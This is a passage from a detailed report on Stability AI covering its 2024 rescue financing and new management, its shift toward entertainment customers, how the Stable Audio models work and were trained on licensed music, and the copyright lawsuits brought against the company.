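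His comparison with OpenAI is fair on research. Stability AI's models were popular, and few companies of its age had released as many. But he conceded that the company had not focused on revenue until late 2023, more than a year after it received the $101 million, and that he had made mistakes in managing people. He and his critics therefore largely agreed on the point that mattered most to the company's survival. A better manager might have kept more of the researchers and committed to less computing, but would still have had to find customers for a model that was free to download.

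### The search for a buyer

Stability AI had been looking for a buyer since the autumn of 2023, even as a spokesperson denied it was for sale. Bergen and Metz reported that it approached Cohere, a Canadian AI company, which declined to talk, and Jasper, which makes AI marketing software. Talks with Hugging Face also failed. The new chief executives laid off staff in April 2024, and in May The Information reported discussions with at least one more potential buyer.

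A buyer would mainly get people and a name. The Decoder listed 70 to 90 researchers and engineers, some technology and the Stable Diffusion brand. The original model was no reason to buy the company, since anyone could already download it. The company also had debt of nearly $100 million and faced lawsuits over the pictures used for training.

An investment could also rescue Stability AI. The Information reported in May that a group including Parker and Akkaraju was discussing one, and suggested that it could bring the company closer to media and entertainment companies that might buy its software. On 16 May a spokesperson told Reuters (2024) that Stability AI was in an "exclusivity period" with a group of technology investors, which normally means that a company has agreed not to negotiate with anyone else for a time.

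## The 2024 rescue and the turn to entertainment companies

The talks ended in a deal on 25 June 2024. Parker became Stability AI's executive chairman, Akkaraju became chief executive, and their investor group put in new money. In its announcement, Stability AI (2024) called the investment an "initial round" and gave no amount. A person familiar with the financing said it totaled about $80 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Stability AI Names New CEO, Raises $80 Million in Fresh Funds* (2024).

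The $80 million of new money was the smaller part of the rescue. Suppliers forgave more than $100 million that Stability AI owed and released it from $300 million of future spending, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI appoints new CEO and closes funding round reportedly worth $80M* (2024). The new money would not have covered the forgiven debt, and even without that debt it would have lasted less than eight months at the rate the company was losing money in early 2024.

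### Who forgave the debt

The Information, as relayed by Complete Music Update, reported that cloud providers and other suppliers had agreed to forgive the $100 million. National Technology News' *UK generative AI firm Stability AI 'raises $80m' in funding* says instead that Stability AI's founders forgave it. That is almost certainly a mistake, because only a creditor can forgive a debt and the company owed this money to its suppliers. A fuller summary of the Journal's report, *Stability AI lands a lifeline from Sean Parker, Greycroft* (2024), also says that suppliers forgave the debt, and adds that most of the $300 million was for cloud computing. None of these reports says how much each supplier gave up.

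Akkaraju led the negotiations before he joined the company. In an on-stage interview that Fortune published in December 2024, he said the suppliers had agreed because Stability AI was "too important to the ecosystem to fail". He said Stable Diffusion had produced 80 per cent of the images his audience saw in 2023, presumably meaning AI-generated images. But people could have kept using Stable Diffusion if the company had failed.

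The suppliers had a more ordinary reason to agree. A cloud provider owed $10 million by a company that goes bankrupt with almost no cash may recover only a few hundred thousand dollars, after a long wait. Forgiving the debt costs the provider little more than that and may keep the company as a customer. Releasing the company from future spending commitments can cost even less if the provider can rent the same chips to someone else.

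### Where the $80 million came from

Company documents seen by DL News show how much some of the investors contributed. The largest investor identified in its article *Lightspeed Ventures among crypto VCs piling millions into startup Stability.AI* was Greycroft, a venture capital firm, with about $20 million. Retspan, a fund backed by Parker, invested almost $12 million, Coatue $4.9 million and Lightspeed $2.4 million. Greycroft put in considerably more than Parker's fund, though news reports usually describe the investor group as his.

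The documents also suggest that Stability AI did not have all $80 million on the day of the announcement. It had issued almost 2 million shares for about $51 million, and it "may" sell roughly 3 million more for the remaining $29 million. *Stability AI seeks to steady ship with fresh fundraise from WPP* (Nicol-Schwarz, 2025) likewise cites earlier reports that the company had raised $50 million in 2024 and wanted another $30 million.

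Coatue and Lightspeed both gave up their places in the boardroom in 2023. Akkaraju presented their return as proof that the new management had won them over, and Coatue did rejoin the board. He also told Fortune that the company had raised the money through a rights offering, which lets existing shareholders buy new shares in proportion to their holdings. He said some bought more than their proportional amount.

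An existing shareholder may take up such an offer to protect its stake. A fund that owns 10 per cent of a company will own 5 per cent if the company doubles its number of shares and the fund buys none of the new ones. The Information expected the rescue to dilute some existing investors in this way. Coatue's $4.9 million was also about a tenth of what it had agreed to invest in 2022. Its return to the board is better evidence of renewed confidence than the amount it invested.

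Mostaque's voting majority had protected him from Coatue in 2023. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Sean Parker and Prem Akkaraju Represented by MTO Corporate Team* (2024), a notice from the two men's law firm, says the June deal would bring "new leadership and control". Bloomberg Law's *Stability AI Is No Longer Controlled by Former CEO Mostaque* (2024) reports that British filings still listed Mostaque as the owner of at least 75 per cent of the shares until October, when he gave up his controlling holding.

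A parent company, Stability AI, Inc., took control of the British company on the same day, 28 October, according to *Stability Ai Ltd* from the company-data service Endole. The timing suggests a reorganisation in which shareholders exchanged their shares in the British company for shares in the parent. Mostaque may therefore still own part of the business, though he no longer controls the British company.

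### Akkaraju, Parker and Weta

Akkaraju came from film rather than AI research. By his own account, he had been Parker's business partner for more than a decade. They had founded the Screening Room, a proposed service to stream new films to homes on the day they opened in cinemas. Akkaraju was its chief executive, and its shareholders included the directors Steven Spielberg, Martin Scorsese and Peter Jackson. The service needed film studios to supply their newest releases, so the two men had already worked on a business that required permission from large rights holders.

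From 2020 to 2022 Akkaraju ran Weta Digital, the New Zealand visual effects company known for *The Lord of the Rings* and *Avatar*. Weta's programmers had written much of the software its artists used. In November 2021 Weta agreed to sell that software business to Unity, which makes tools for building video games. SiliconANGLE gives the price as $1.625 billion, although it dates the sale to 2019.

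Akkaraju told Fortune that after the sale he and Parker wanted to do "the AI version of what we just did". He said that deciding which tools to build at Weta had been easy because he asked the directors what they wanted. He intended to run Stability AI the same way, with artists involved at the highest level of the company.

The Weta sale supports this plan only in part. One buyer paid a great deal for software built around the needs of film artists, but Stability AI needs many customers to keep paying for its tools. Weta's artists had also tested their software on finished films for years before the sale, while Stability AI's best-known model had spread among hobbyists and developers.

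### From free models to custom ones

In June 2024 Parker promised that Stability AI would remain committed to open-source principles. He also named four areas for growth, in the announcement by Stability AI:

- managed services for developers working with images, video and audio;
- custom models for companies;
- production tools for everyone from independent creators to major studios;
- technology for other companies' consumer products, including games and design software.

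It is hard to charge for a model that people can download for free, but Stability AI can sell custom versions. Suppose a games company has 20,000 paintings of its fictional world. Stability AI can train one of its models further on those paintings so that the model produces new scenery in the same style. Nobody else can offer that model without the paintings. The games company also pays for the engineers' time, for help fitting the model into its artists' software, and perhaps for running it. Stability AI can still give away the underlying general model and benefit from outside developers' improvements to it.

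Akkaraju accepted much of the criticism of the old business, telling Fortune that he tended to agree that selling general-purpose models on their own was "a race to the bottom." He thought the money was in software built on top of the models. Stability AI would still earn what it could from licences and from its API, which lets customers' software send requests to models on Stability AI's servers. It would also build a complete set of AI production tools for film and television, games, and advertising.

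That December list did not include music, although Parker had mentioned it in June. The company already had Stable Audio, but Akkaraju described the company's future in terms of pictures. The plan to supply music professionals grew out of a strategy first designed for film studios.

A film studio rarely makes an effects shot in one piece. For a ship in a storm, artists may create the water, hull, rain and sky separately and then combine them, a process called compositing. If the director wants bigger waves, the artists can change the water and leave the ship alone. A model that turns a sentence into a finished video clip gives them much less control, so Akkaraju wanted AI tools that make the separate elements. The same reasoning applies to music, where a producer may want only a bass line.

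### James Cameron joins the board

The film director James Cameron joined the board in September 2024. He had worked with Akkaraju on the second *Avatar* film, and Akkaraju had asked him earlier in the year whether Stability AI was worth a closer look. Hays (2024), reporting from the same Fortune event in *Stability AI’s new CEO, hired six months ago, says business growing*, wrote that Cameron agreed it was. Cameron also invested his own money.

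In his statement on joining, Cameron called the combination of generative AI and computer-generated imagery the "next wave". The technology writer Siegler thought the comparison shrewd, because computer-generated imagery is now normal in film-making and, in his view, created more jobs than it destroyed. That history may reassure Hollywood, but it is weak evidence about AI's effect on jobs, because AI could do work that computer graphics still left to artists.

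Cameron's board seat gave Stability AI advice and a famous supporter, but it did not commit any studio to buying the company's tools. His needs also differ from those of ordinary film-makers, few of whom have the budget or technical staff of an *Avatar* film.

### WPP and Electronic Arts

WPP, the British advertising group, invested an undisclosed amount in Stability AI in March 2025. Nicol-Schwarz reported that, as part of the deal, WPP planned to use Stability AI's models in its image, video and audio work, and the two companies would set up joint research and development. Nicol-Schwarz mentioned no minimum that WPP had to spend, so it is unclear how much income the agreement guaranteed.

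An advertising group is a sensible early customer because it produces many versions of the same material, such as one picture of a car with a different background for each country, and a small saving on each version adds up. WPP also had a reason to prefer Stability AI's tools after buying shares in the company, so its business is weaker evidence of demand than a contract with a customer that had no stake would be.

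Stability AI then agreed with Electronic Arts in October 2025 to develop AI models, tools and workflows for game makers. Its 3D researchers were to work directly with Electronic Arts' artists and developers. One of the first projects was to generate materials, the digital surfaces that make an object look like rusted metal or wet stone as the light changes. Another was to turn written prompts into rough versions of whole 3D environments, so that designers could try out a setting before anyone built it in detail.

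Electronic Arts was not yet a shareholder at that point. It bought its shares in the August 2026 round, after it had almost a year to see what the partnership produced, so the investment is modestly encouraging. Neither company has disclosed how much Electronic Arts pays for the work.

By 2026 Stability AI was describing its business as "products and solutions designed for specific production workflows". It announced plans to spend part of the August money on expanding its professional services arm. Professional services bring in money sooner than subscriptions, but they need more staff for each new customer. Stability AI can sell the same plugin to thousands of musicians, while a model adapted for one games company may be of little use to an advertising agency.

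### Testing the claims about debt and growth

At the Fortune event in December 2024, Akkaraju said that Stability AI had a clean balance sheet, no debt and "triple digit growth". He declined to give the revenue figure, saying the head of marketing would not let him. He also said that Apple had been closer to bankruptcy in 1997, when it was 90 days away, than Stability AI had been. The comparison was generous to Stability AI, whose internal forecast in October 2023 showed about ten days' worth of cash.

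The British company's accounts for 2024 allow a partial test. Stability AI filed them on 27 December 2025, almost three months after the due date that Companies House had listed. Endole gives the main figures, here with approximate dollar values:

| British company, 2024 | Pounds | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover for the year | £43.93 million | $56 million |
| Cash at year end | £19.05 million | $24 million |
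| Total assets at year end | £23.47 million | $29 million |
| Total liabilities at year end | £65.18 million | $82 million |

The turnover fits the claim of rapid growth, since it is about five times the $11 million that Stability AI had forecast for 2023. The Information had reported revenue of less than $5 million for the first quarter of 2024, so the other three quarters would have had to average about $17 million each.

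But the 2023 accounts did not give turnover, and the October forecast may have been wrong, so nobody can calculate the true growth rate from them. The 2024 figure could also include payments from the American parent, which count as turnover for the British company but are not sales to outside customers. Turnover also does not show whether the company made a profit.

The claim of "no debt" is harder to judge. Three weeks after Akkaraju made it, the British company's liabilities exceeded its assets by £41.71 million. But liabilities also include unpaid bills, money received for work not yet done and sums owed to other companies in the same group. If the American parent raised money from investors and lent it to the British company, the loan would count among the British company's liabilities even though the group owed nothing to a bank. Akkaraju may therefore have been right about outside debt,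 but the British company's balance sheet was not clean in the usual sense.

Total liabilities rose by £9.32 million during 2024, even though suppliers forgave about $100 million in bills that year. If the British company owed those bills, it must have taken on other liabilities to replace them, possibly a loan from its parent. But the company had nearly six times as much cash as a year earlier, so it was no longer in immediate danger of running out.

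Staff numbers are less informative because the British accounts evidently leave out much of the workforce. The British company had 59 employees in 2024, up from 45, but The Decoder's *Stability AI gets new CEO and funding* put the total at about 170 in June, and Akkaraju said he had found more than 90 people in the research teams alone. The increase at the British company could reflect new hiring or a transfer of staff within the group.

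### What makes up the $232 million

In August 2026 Stability AI said it had raised $232 million since Akkaraju's appointment, through two equity rounds and convertible notes. The company gave a separate figure only for the Series B, so the rest of the breakdown depends on press reports.

| Step | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Total since June 2024 | $232 million | Company announcement |
| Less the Series B of August 2026 | $76 million | Company announcement |
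| Raised before the Series B | $156 million | Subtraction |
| Less the June 2024 round | About $80 million | Press reports |
| Left for convertible notes and other money | About $76 million | Inference |

The amount in the last line is separate from the Series B and matches its size only by coincidence. It is also the least certain, because if Stability AI sold only the first $51 million of shares in the 2024 round and not the other $29 million, then about $105 million came from notes and other sources.

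Stability AI was reportedly seeking another $30 million when WPP invested, so WPP may have bought some of the remaining shares from the 2024 round, which would make its investment part of the $80 million. If WPP instead lent the money through a convertible note, the investment is included in the last line.

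## The first Stable Audio models and their licensed training data, 2023 to 2025

Stability AI had been selling a music generator trained on licensed recordings for nine months when Parker and Akkaraju took over. It announced Stable Audio in a press release on 13 September 2023. This was the company's first commercial audio product, although it had already developed an open-source music project called Harmonai, according to Complete Music Update's *Stability AI launches music-generating AI tool* (2023). Users typed a description into a website and got back a clip. Free clips lasted up to 20 seconds, while subscribers could make 90-second clips and use them commercially. Music Business Worldwide reported that products with more than 100,000 monthly users needed a separate licence. Stability AI's *Announcing Stable Audio, a product for music & sound generation* recommended the tool to musicians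 who wanted samples for their own tracks, so the idea of selling to musicians also dates from Mostaque's time.

These were the main Stable Audio models that the company released from 2023 to 2025:

| Model | Released | Longest clip | Time to generate it | How people could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Audio 1.0 | September 2023 | 95 seconds (90 on the website) | 8 seconds | Website |
| Stable Audio 2.0 | April 2024 | 3 minutes (4 minutes 45 seconds in the research version) | 13 seconds for the research version | Website, with an API to follow |
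| Stable Audio Open | Mid-2024 | 47 seconds | About 5 seconds | Downloadable weights |
| Stable Audio 2.5 | September 2025 | 3 minutes | Under 2 seconds | Website, API or the customer's own servers |

The times come from Stability AI's own measurements on different chips, so they are only roughly comparable.

### How latent diffusion makes sound

All four models use latent diffusion. *Fast Timing-Conditioned Latent Audio Diffusion* (Evans, Carr and colleagues, 2024) explains how the first one works. An autoencoder compresses sound into a much shorter series of numbers. A second network generates a new series by removing noise, guided by a text description and a requested length. The autoencoder then turns the new series back into sound.

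Compression matters because digital audio contains so many numbers. One second of CD-quality stereo has 44,100 for the left channel and 44,100 for the right. The first autoencoder replaced every 1,024 samples of stereo sound, about a forty-third of a second, with 64 numbers:

- Before compression, one second takes 2 × 44,100 = 88,200 numbers.
- After compression, it takes 44,100 ÷ 1,024 ≈ 43 time steps of 64 numbers each, or about 2,756 numbers.
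- The compressed version is therefore 32 times smaller.

The autoencoder shrinks a 95-second clip from more than 8 million numbers to about 262,000. The researchers trained one half of it to compress recordings and the other half, the decoder, to rebuild them, adjusting both to make the rebuilt sound match the original. This training, rather than a person, determines what each of the 64 numbers represents. Some detail is still lost. When Evans and colleagues ran several thousand training recordings through the autoencoder, the rebuilt versions scored slightly worse than the originals on a measure of realism, though the researchers could hardly hear the difference. This loss also limits the quality of generated music, which has to pass through the same decoder.

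To train the noise-removal network, the software mixes random noise into a compressed recording, and the network has to work out how to undo the damage. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a later Stability AI model, which Novack, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Text-to-Audio Generation with Adversarial Post-Training*, describe. If *x*₀ is a number from the compressed recording, *ε* is a random number and *t* is the proportion of noise, the noisy number is:

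*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*x*₀ + *tε*

The network receives *x*ₜ and *t* and has to predict *v* = *ε* − *x*₀, the difference between the noise and the recording. Suppose one number in the recording is 0.8, the random number mixed with it is −0.4, and the mixture is a quarter noise. The noisy number is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5, and the correct prediction is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. Subtracting a quarter of −1.2 from 0.5 gives the original 0.8.

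To make new music, the computer starts with only random numbers and no underlying recording. The network still predicts what to remove, the computer removes a little of it, and the process repeats. The first Stable Audio used 100 steps. A single step would not work because many different pieces could fit the prompt, and the network's first prediction is close to an average of them all, which would sound muddled. Each small step rules out some of those possibilities.

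The text description influences every step. AudioSparx, the music library that supplied the recordings, also provided details such as their tempo, genre, mood and instruments. The training software assembled prompts from random selections of these details, so that users could later specify a tempo or leave it out. It also left out the whole prompt a tenth of the time, so the finished model can make one prediction with the prompt and another without it, then exaggerate the difference. If a number in the prediction is 0.50 without the prompt and 0.52 with it, the first model's setting of 6 raises it to about 0.62. This technique, called classifier-free guidance, makes the music follow the prompt more closely but doubles the number of predictions.

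Two further inputs control the length. During training, the network receives the second at which an excerpt starts and the total length of the original recording. For an excerpt that starts 14 seconds into a three-minute track, these are 14 and 180. A user who wants a 30-second clip sets them to 0 and 30. The model then generates 30 seconds of music and 65 seconds of silence, which the software can cut. The same inputs help the model learn how pieces begin and end. Earlier systems commonly trained on random excerpts without this information, so their music could start or stop mid-phrase.

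Evans and colleagues compared Stable Audio with the stereo version of Meta's MusicGen in a test with 19 listeners. The listeners heard an introduction in 92 per cent of Stable Audio's clips and an ending in 89 per cent, against 53 and 16 per cent for MusicGen. But they heard musical development more often in MusicGen's clips, and they rated the two models equally for melody and harmony. Stable Audio was also faster, since MusicGen took almost five minutes to generate 95 seconds of audio.

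### The AudioSparx licence

AudioSparx is a stock music library, which licenses ready-made tracks for uses such as advertisements and videos. It supplied 806,284 audio files totalling 19,500 hours. Two-thirds of the files were music, a quarter were sound effects and 9 per cent were recordings of single instruments. Music made up 94 per cent of the total file size.

Stability AI agreed to share revenue with AudioSparx in exchange for the training data, according to *Stability AI’s outgoing head of audio reckons GenAI is broken* (Smith, 2023), an interview for the news site Sifted. Neither Smith nor Stability AI gave a percentage. For scale, $1 million divided equally among the files would come to $1.24 each.

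AudioSparx's artists could opt out of the training. Stability AI repeats this on its training data page, where it also confirms that it trained Stable Audio 1.0 and 2.0 only on AudioSparx music, but it doesn't say how many artists opted out. The researchers gave the same total, 806,284 files, for both versions, and Music Business Worldwide's *Stability AI launches new audio models that can generate 6-minute music tracks* gives that number for the company's 2026 models too. Either no files were removed from the collection after the first model or the researchers reused an old count.

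Stability AI disclosed more about its training data than some competitors. *The Artist is Present* (2025), a study of how AI music tools imitate artists, contrasts Stable Audio and MusicGen, whose training data was documented, with Suno and Udio, which had disclosed little or nothing about theirs. Using AudioSparx was also practical, because Stability AI could get hundreds of thousands of recordings, with descriptions attached, by negotiating with one library.

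### Why Ed Newton-Rex resigned

Ed Newton-Rex, a composer, led the team that built Stable Audio. He had founded Jukedeck, an early AI music company, and sold it to TikTok's owner, ByteDance, in 2019. He resigned from Stability AI in November 2023, two months after Stable Audio launched and shortly after *Time* named it one of the year's best inventions.

In his resignation statement, Newton-Rex wrote that he was proud of Stable Audio and thanked Mostaque for the chance to build it, but he objected to the company's view that it could train models on copyrighted work without permission. In a 23-page response to the US Copyright Office's request for comments on AI, Stability AI called AI development an "acceptable, transformative, and socially-beneficial use of existing content" that fair use protects. Complete Music Update (2023) quoted a passage in which the company also argued that training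 AI models serves copyright law's purpose of promoting progress. It had reported earlier that month that OpenAI took the same position in its own submission.

"Transformative" is a legal term for a use that turns existing material into something new. Mostaque had argued in an earlier interview with Sifted that Stable Diffusion's pictures were transformative. Newton-Rex relied on a different part of the fair use rule, the effect on the market for the original work. He could not see how the training could be fair use, because generative models can produce works that compete with the ones they trained on.

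A composer might sell a one-minute guitar piece for use in advertisements. If an AI company trains a model on it without asking, an advertiser who would have bought the piece could instead generate a different one for a few cents. The composer would lose the sale even though the advertiser hadn't copied her music. Under Newton-Rex's argument, that loss counts against fair use because the company used her work to build the competing product. A defender of fair use could reply that copyright has never protected composers from competition by new music, and that a human who studied her piece and wrote another guitar tune could have taken the same sale. Much of the dispute depends on whether a court should count such competition as harm.

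The AudioSparx deal somewhat strengthened Newton-Rex's side by showing that an AI company could buy permission to train. A rights holder could therefore argue that unlicensed training destroys a market for such permission. Stability AI could answer that licensing music from one library is much easier than finding the owners of a vast collection of pictures from the web.

Newton-Rex also objected on moral grounds, regardless of the law. He told the BBC in *AI chief quits over 'exploitative' copyright row* that using creative work without consent was "exploitative". But he told Smith that he did not think AI companies were acting out of malice, and he was open to payment as a share of revenue, an upfront fee or shares in the company. He wanted consent to be the legal minimum. An opt-out is a weak form of consent because the work of an artist who never responds stays in the training data.

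Stability AI thanked him for his work, and Mostaque answered his post by sharing the Copyright Office submission. The company could, without contradiction, believe that the law did not require permission and still buy permission for music, to avoid lawsuits or to reassure customers. But this meant that Stability AI had chosen to license data for one product without committing to do so for others.

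### Longer pieces with Stable Audio 2.0

Stability AI launched Stable Audio 2.0 on 3 April 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI debuts Stable Audio 2.0 model for generating sound clips* (2024). Mostaque had resigned twelve days earlier and the company was short of money. The new model could generate three minutes of music, and the research version could generate 4 minutes 45 seconds. Evans, Zukowski and colleagues (2024) chose that limit in *Long-form music generation with latent diffusion* because it is longer than most popular songs.

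Two changes made the extra length possible. The new autoencoder used 21.5 time steps per second instead of 43, so it represented a second of stereo with about 1,378 numbers. The researchers also replaced the noise-removal network, a U-Net, with a transformer. A U-Net processes a signal by shrinking it in stages and expanding it again. A transformer compares every time step directly with every other, which helps it repeat an opening theme three minutes later. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of steps, so halving the steps cuts the comparisons to a quarter. The research version handled three times as much music as the first model with about 50 per cent more steps.

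Training took about 104,000 chip-hours in total, though that figure may leave out failed experiments. This equals about 26 hours' use of a 4,000-chip cluster, the size Stability AI was renting in 2022. A music model was cheap to train for a company that had forecast spending $99 million on computing in 2023.

In a listening test with 26 music producers and researchers, the full-length clips scored 4.5 out of 5 for sound quality and 4.3 for musicality, compared with 2.8 and 2.6 for MusicGen. Real recordings, which listeners heard only in two-minute versions, scored 4.6 on both. Evans and colleagues picked outstanding examples of their model's output for the test. They also looked for good examples from MusicGen but had trouble finding any with a coherent structure. The scores therefore show that their model could sometimes come close to professional recordings, but are little evidence of what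 a typical user would get.

The researchers also checked whether the model copied its training data. Models are more likely to memorise repeated recordings, and the researchers found 5,566 of these in the AudioSparx files. They generated music from the descriptions of those recordings and from several hundred others. Software picked out the 50 results closest to the training data, and the researchers heard no copies among them. This is stronger evidence that the model doesn't copy whole recordings than that it doesn't copy short melodies, because the software compared the overall character of the sound and might not have flagged a familiar tune on a different instrument.

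Version 2.0 also accepted recordings as input. The computer starts from a user's recording with noise mixed in, rather than from pure noise, so the result keeps some of the recording's rhythm and shape. A person can beatbox a pattern and get realistic drums. The humming and beatboxing controls that Stability AI was promising in October 2026 therefore build on a technique its researchers had demonstrated two and a half years earlier. Because users could upload somebody else's song, the company hired Audible Magic, which identifies recordings, to screen the uploads, according to Stability AI's *Introducing Stable Audio 2.0*.

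The model could produce voice-like melodies but not intelligible words. The AudioSparx collection included some vocal music, but the researchers had not given the model any lyrics to learn from.

### Stable Audio Open and free recordings

Versions 1.0 and 2.0 ran only on Stability AI's servers. In mid-2024 the company released a related model with open weights, described in *Stable Audio Open* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2024). (The co-author is Julian Parker, a Stability AI researcher.) The company first allowed only non-commercial use, according to *Audio Generation Clear of Copyrights*. It now offers the model under its Community License and refers commercial users to separate terms (Stability AI, *Stable Audio Open 1.0*). People could adapt the model with modest equipment. For example, one user retrained it on piano loops with two workstation graphics cards.

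Stability AI trained this model on 486,492 recordings from two websites, Freesound and the Free Music Archive. The recordings' owners had released them under Creative Commons licences, which give everyone permission in advance, so the company did not have to negotiate with the owners or pay them. More than half of the recordings carried the CC0 label, meaning the owner had given up all rights as far as the law allows. Most of the others required credit, so Stability AI published a list of attributions.

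People might have uploaded music they had no right to share. The researchers used software to find Freesound recordings with at least 30 seconds of music and sent those to Audible Magic. They removed whatever it flagged, which was mostly field recordings with commercial music playing in the background. They compared the details of Free Music Archive tracks with a large database of commercial songs, and people reviewed the possible matches. These checks were more thorough than relying on the uploader's word, but they could miss a short sample on Freesound or a stolen track with a false title.

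Stable Audio Open is useful evidence about the value of licensed music because its design is so close to version 2.0's. The researchers compared the models using a measure of how far generated clips differ, as a group, from real recordings. Lower scores are better:

| Model | Instrumental music | Sound effects and other everyday sounds |
|---|---|---|
| MusicGen | 190.5 | Not tested |
| Stable Audio 1.0 | 142.5 | 103.7 |
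| Stable Audio 2.0 | 71.3 | 116.1 |
| Stable Audio Open | 96.5 | 78.2 |

The open model was better than version 2.0 at sound effects and worse at music. That matches its training data, which included 6,330 hours from Freesound, mostly sounds and short musical fragments, but only 970 hours from the Free Music Archive. AudioSparx had supplied about 18,000 hours of music, if music's share of the hours matches its share of the file sizes. Evans and colleagues attribute the open model's weakness at music to the shortage of high-quality music under Creative Commons licences. The comparison isn't perfect, since the two models also used different text encoders and were built to generate audio of different lengths. But it supports the idea that a company that wants a good music model must either license music from someone who owns a lot of it or train without permission.

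### Faster generation and Stable Audio 2.5

A musician who waits ten seconds for each attempt at a drum loop will make fewer attempts. To shorten the wait, Novack and colleagues set out to cut the number of noise-removal steps, using a smaller version of Stable Audio Open trained only on the Freesound recordings.

The researchers trained the finished model a second time, against another network called a discriminator. The discriminator receives a real clip and a generated clip for the same prompt and learns to rate the real one as more realistic, while the generator learns to close the gap. This penalises the blurred averages that ordinary training produces, so the generator can take larger steps. Because a realistic clip can still fail to match its prompt, the researchers also trained the discriminator to mark down real clips paired with the wrong descriptions. Without this training, the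 generated clips matched their prompts much less well.

The fast model needed eight steps and no classifier-free guidance. It generated about 12 seconds of stereo sound in 75 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, and in about 7 seconds on a phone. Novack and colleagues describe this as 100 times faster than Stable Audio Open, but the measurements in their results table imply about 44 times. Fourteen listeners rated the fast model's clips as more varied than the original's (4.4 against 4.0 out of 5) but lower in sound quality (3.5 against 4.0). The researchers did not consider the drop in quality statistically significant, but a test with 14 people could easily miss a real decline.

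RightsTech's *Stability AI’s enterprise audio model cuts production time from weeks to minutes* (2025) reported that Stability AI used the same training method in Stable Audio 2.5, released in September 2025. Zach Evans, the head of audio research, told the technology site VentureBeat that the new version needed eight steps where version 2.0 had needed about 50, though the published tests of 2.0 used 100. That was fast at the time, but the company's 2026 models, which *Stable Audio 3* (2026) describes, make up to 6 minutes 20 seconds of audio in under two seconds on a newer chip.

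Version 2.5 was the first commercial Stable Audio model under Parker and Akkaraju. In line with their strategy, Stability AI marketed it to companies that wanted their own sound in advertisements, shops and games. The company offered to train custom versions on a customer's sound library, and worked with amp, a sound branding agency owned by WPP, a Stability AI shareholder. A new inpainting feature let users supply part of a track and have the model generate the rest. Stability AI said the music had better structure and followed prompts more closely, but gave no test scores in its announcement.

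The announcement of version 2.5 also described the training data only as "fully licensed". For version 2.0, Stability AI had named AudioSparx and given the number of files. The company now says on its training data page that it made "more data partnership deals" for later models, but it doesn't name the partners. The new management still promised licensed data, but customers of version 2.5 had less information to check that promise.

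## Copyright lawsuits against Stability AI, 2023 to 2026

Jerry Anders, a musician who records as Anders Manga, sued Stability AI and Navarr Enterprises, which trades as AudioSparx, on 29 December 2025 over the training of Stable Audio. His suit challenges the AudioSparx licence. Four other suits still matter to Stability AI, all of them about images.

| Who sued | Where and under which law | Product | Position in December 2026 |
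|---|---|---|---|
| Jerry Anders | North Carolina; US copyright | Stable Audio | Stability AI won in March 2026 |
| Getty Images | London; UK copyright and trademarks | Stable Diffusion | Stability AI mostly won in 2025; Getty has appealed |
| Getty Images | Northern California; US copyright, trademarks and unfair competition | Stable Diffusion | Most claims are going ahead |
| Sarah Andersen and other artists | Northern California; US copyright | Stable Diffusion | Next major hearing on 17 February 2027 |
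| Evox Productions | California; US copyright | Image generators | Early stage |

### The musician's suit over Stable Audio

Anders represented himself. *Musician Anders Manga (Jerry Anders) files pro se copyright complaint* (2025), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a site that tracks AI copyright cases, summarises his complaint. He alleges that he stopped working with AudioSparx and opted out of its training deal with Stability AI in 2025. He says he then asked both companies again, through a lawyer, to remove his music from the training data, and that they kept using it. The dispute is over recordings he had licensed to AudioSparx, which the court's orders call his "musical works" without giving their titles or number.

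Navarr asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that Anders had already given permission. The judge agreed on 23 March 2026 and refused to reconsider on 6 May. The second ruling, *Anders v. Stability AI US Services Corp* (US District Court for the Western District of North Carolina, 2026), explains why. About ten years earlier, Anders had signed a contract that gave Navarr a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" right to sub-license his works (pass his permission on to others) "for all types of commercial and consumer uses". Navarr could therefore let Stability AI copy the music, so the copying was not infringement. Anders could not undo this by leaving AudioSparx, because the permission was irrevocable.

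The contract also automatically enrolled new artists in deals with outside companies. They had ten days to opt out, and after that Navarr alone decided whether to remove anything. Anders submitted public statements by the defendants suggesting that artists had to opt in to AI training, or at least could opt out of it. The two sides disagreed about whether he had been given a reasonable chance to opt out. The court held that none of this mattered to a copyright claim, since public statements did not change the contract he had signed. It did not decide whether a broken promise about opting out could support another type of claim.

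Navarr filed the winning motion. Stability AI benefited from the same contract, and the May orders contain no mention of a separate defence by the company. The case is over unless Anders appealed.

Navarr then asked for $52,152 in legal fees. The US District Court for the Western District of North Carolina refused, noting that Anders appeared to have earned less than $100 in royalties over the ten years. It also found that the defendants might be partly to blame for the confusion over opting out.

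The ruling supports Stability AI's description of its data as licensed in the legal sense, but gives much weaker support to the idea that musicians agreed to the training. Anders signed his contract years before Stable Audio existed, and an artist on the same terms who missed the ten-day window can withdraw only if Navarr allows it. The ruling also depends on the wording of one contract. A musician with a narrower agreement, or a co-writer who never signed one, might have a stronger case.

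### Getty Images in the High Court

Getty Images, which licenses photographs to publishers and advertisers, sued Stability AI in London in 2023, alleging that the company had trained Stable Diffusion on Getty's pictures without permission. Getty dropped its most closely watched claims before Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave judgment on 4 November 2025.

Getty had originally claimed that training Stable Diffusion infringed its copyright. UK copyright law covers copying in the UK, and Getty accepted by the end of the trial that it had no evidence of training there, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. Getty also abandoned its claim over the pictures Stable Diffusion produced. A third claim, under a separate database right, depended on the other two, so it ended too.

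Getty abandoned these claims only after the witnesses had testified. The judge formally dismissed them at a later hearing, recorded in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). She insisted on stating in her order that Getty had abandoned them, so that nobody could later suggest the court had ruled on them. The judgment therefore does not establish that training on copyrighted work is legal in the UK.

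Getty's remaining claim was for secondary infringement, which normally applies to people who trade in pirated goods. Someone who imports a crate of counterfeit CDs may be liable even though somebody else copied them abroad. Getty had to show that Stable Diffusion was an "article" and an "infringing copy", and that Stability AI knew or had reason to believe it was infringing.

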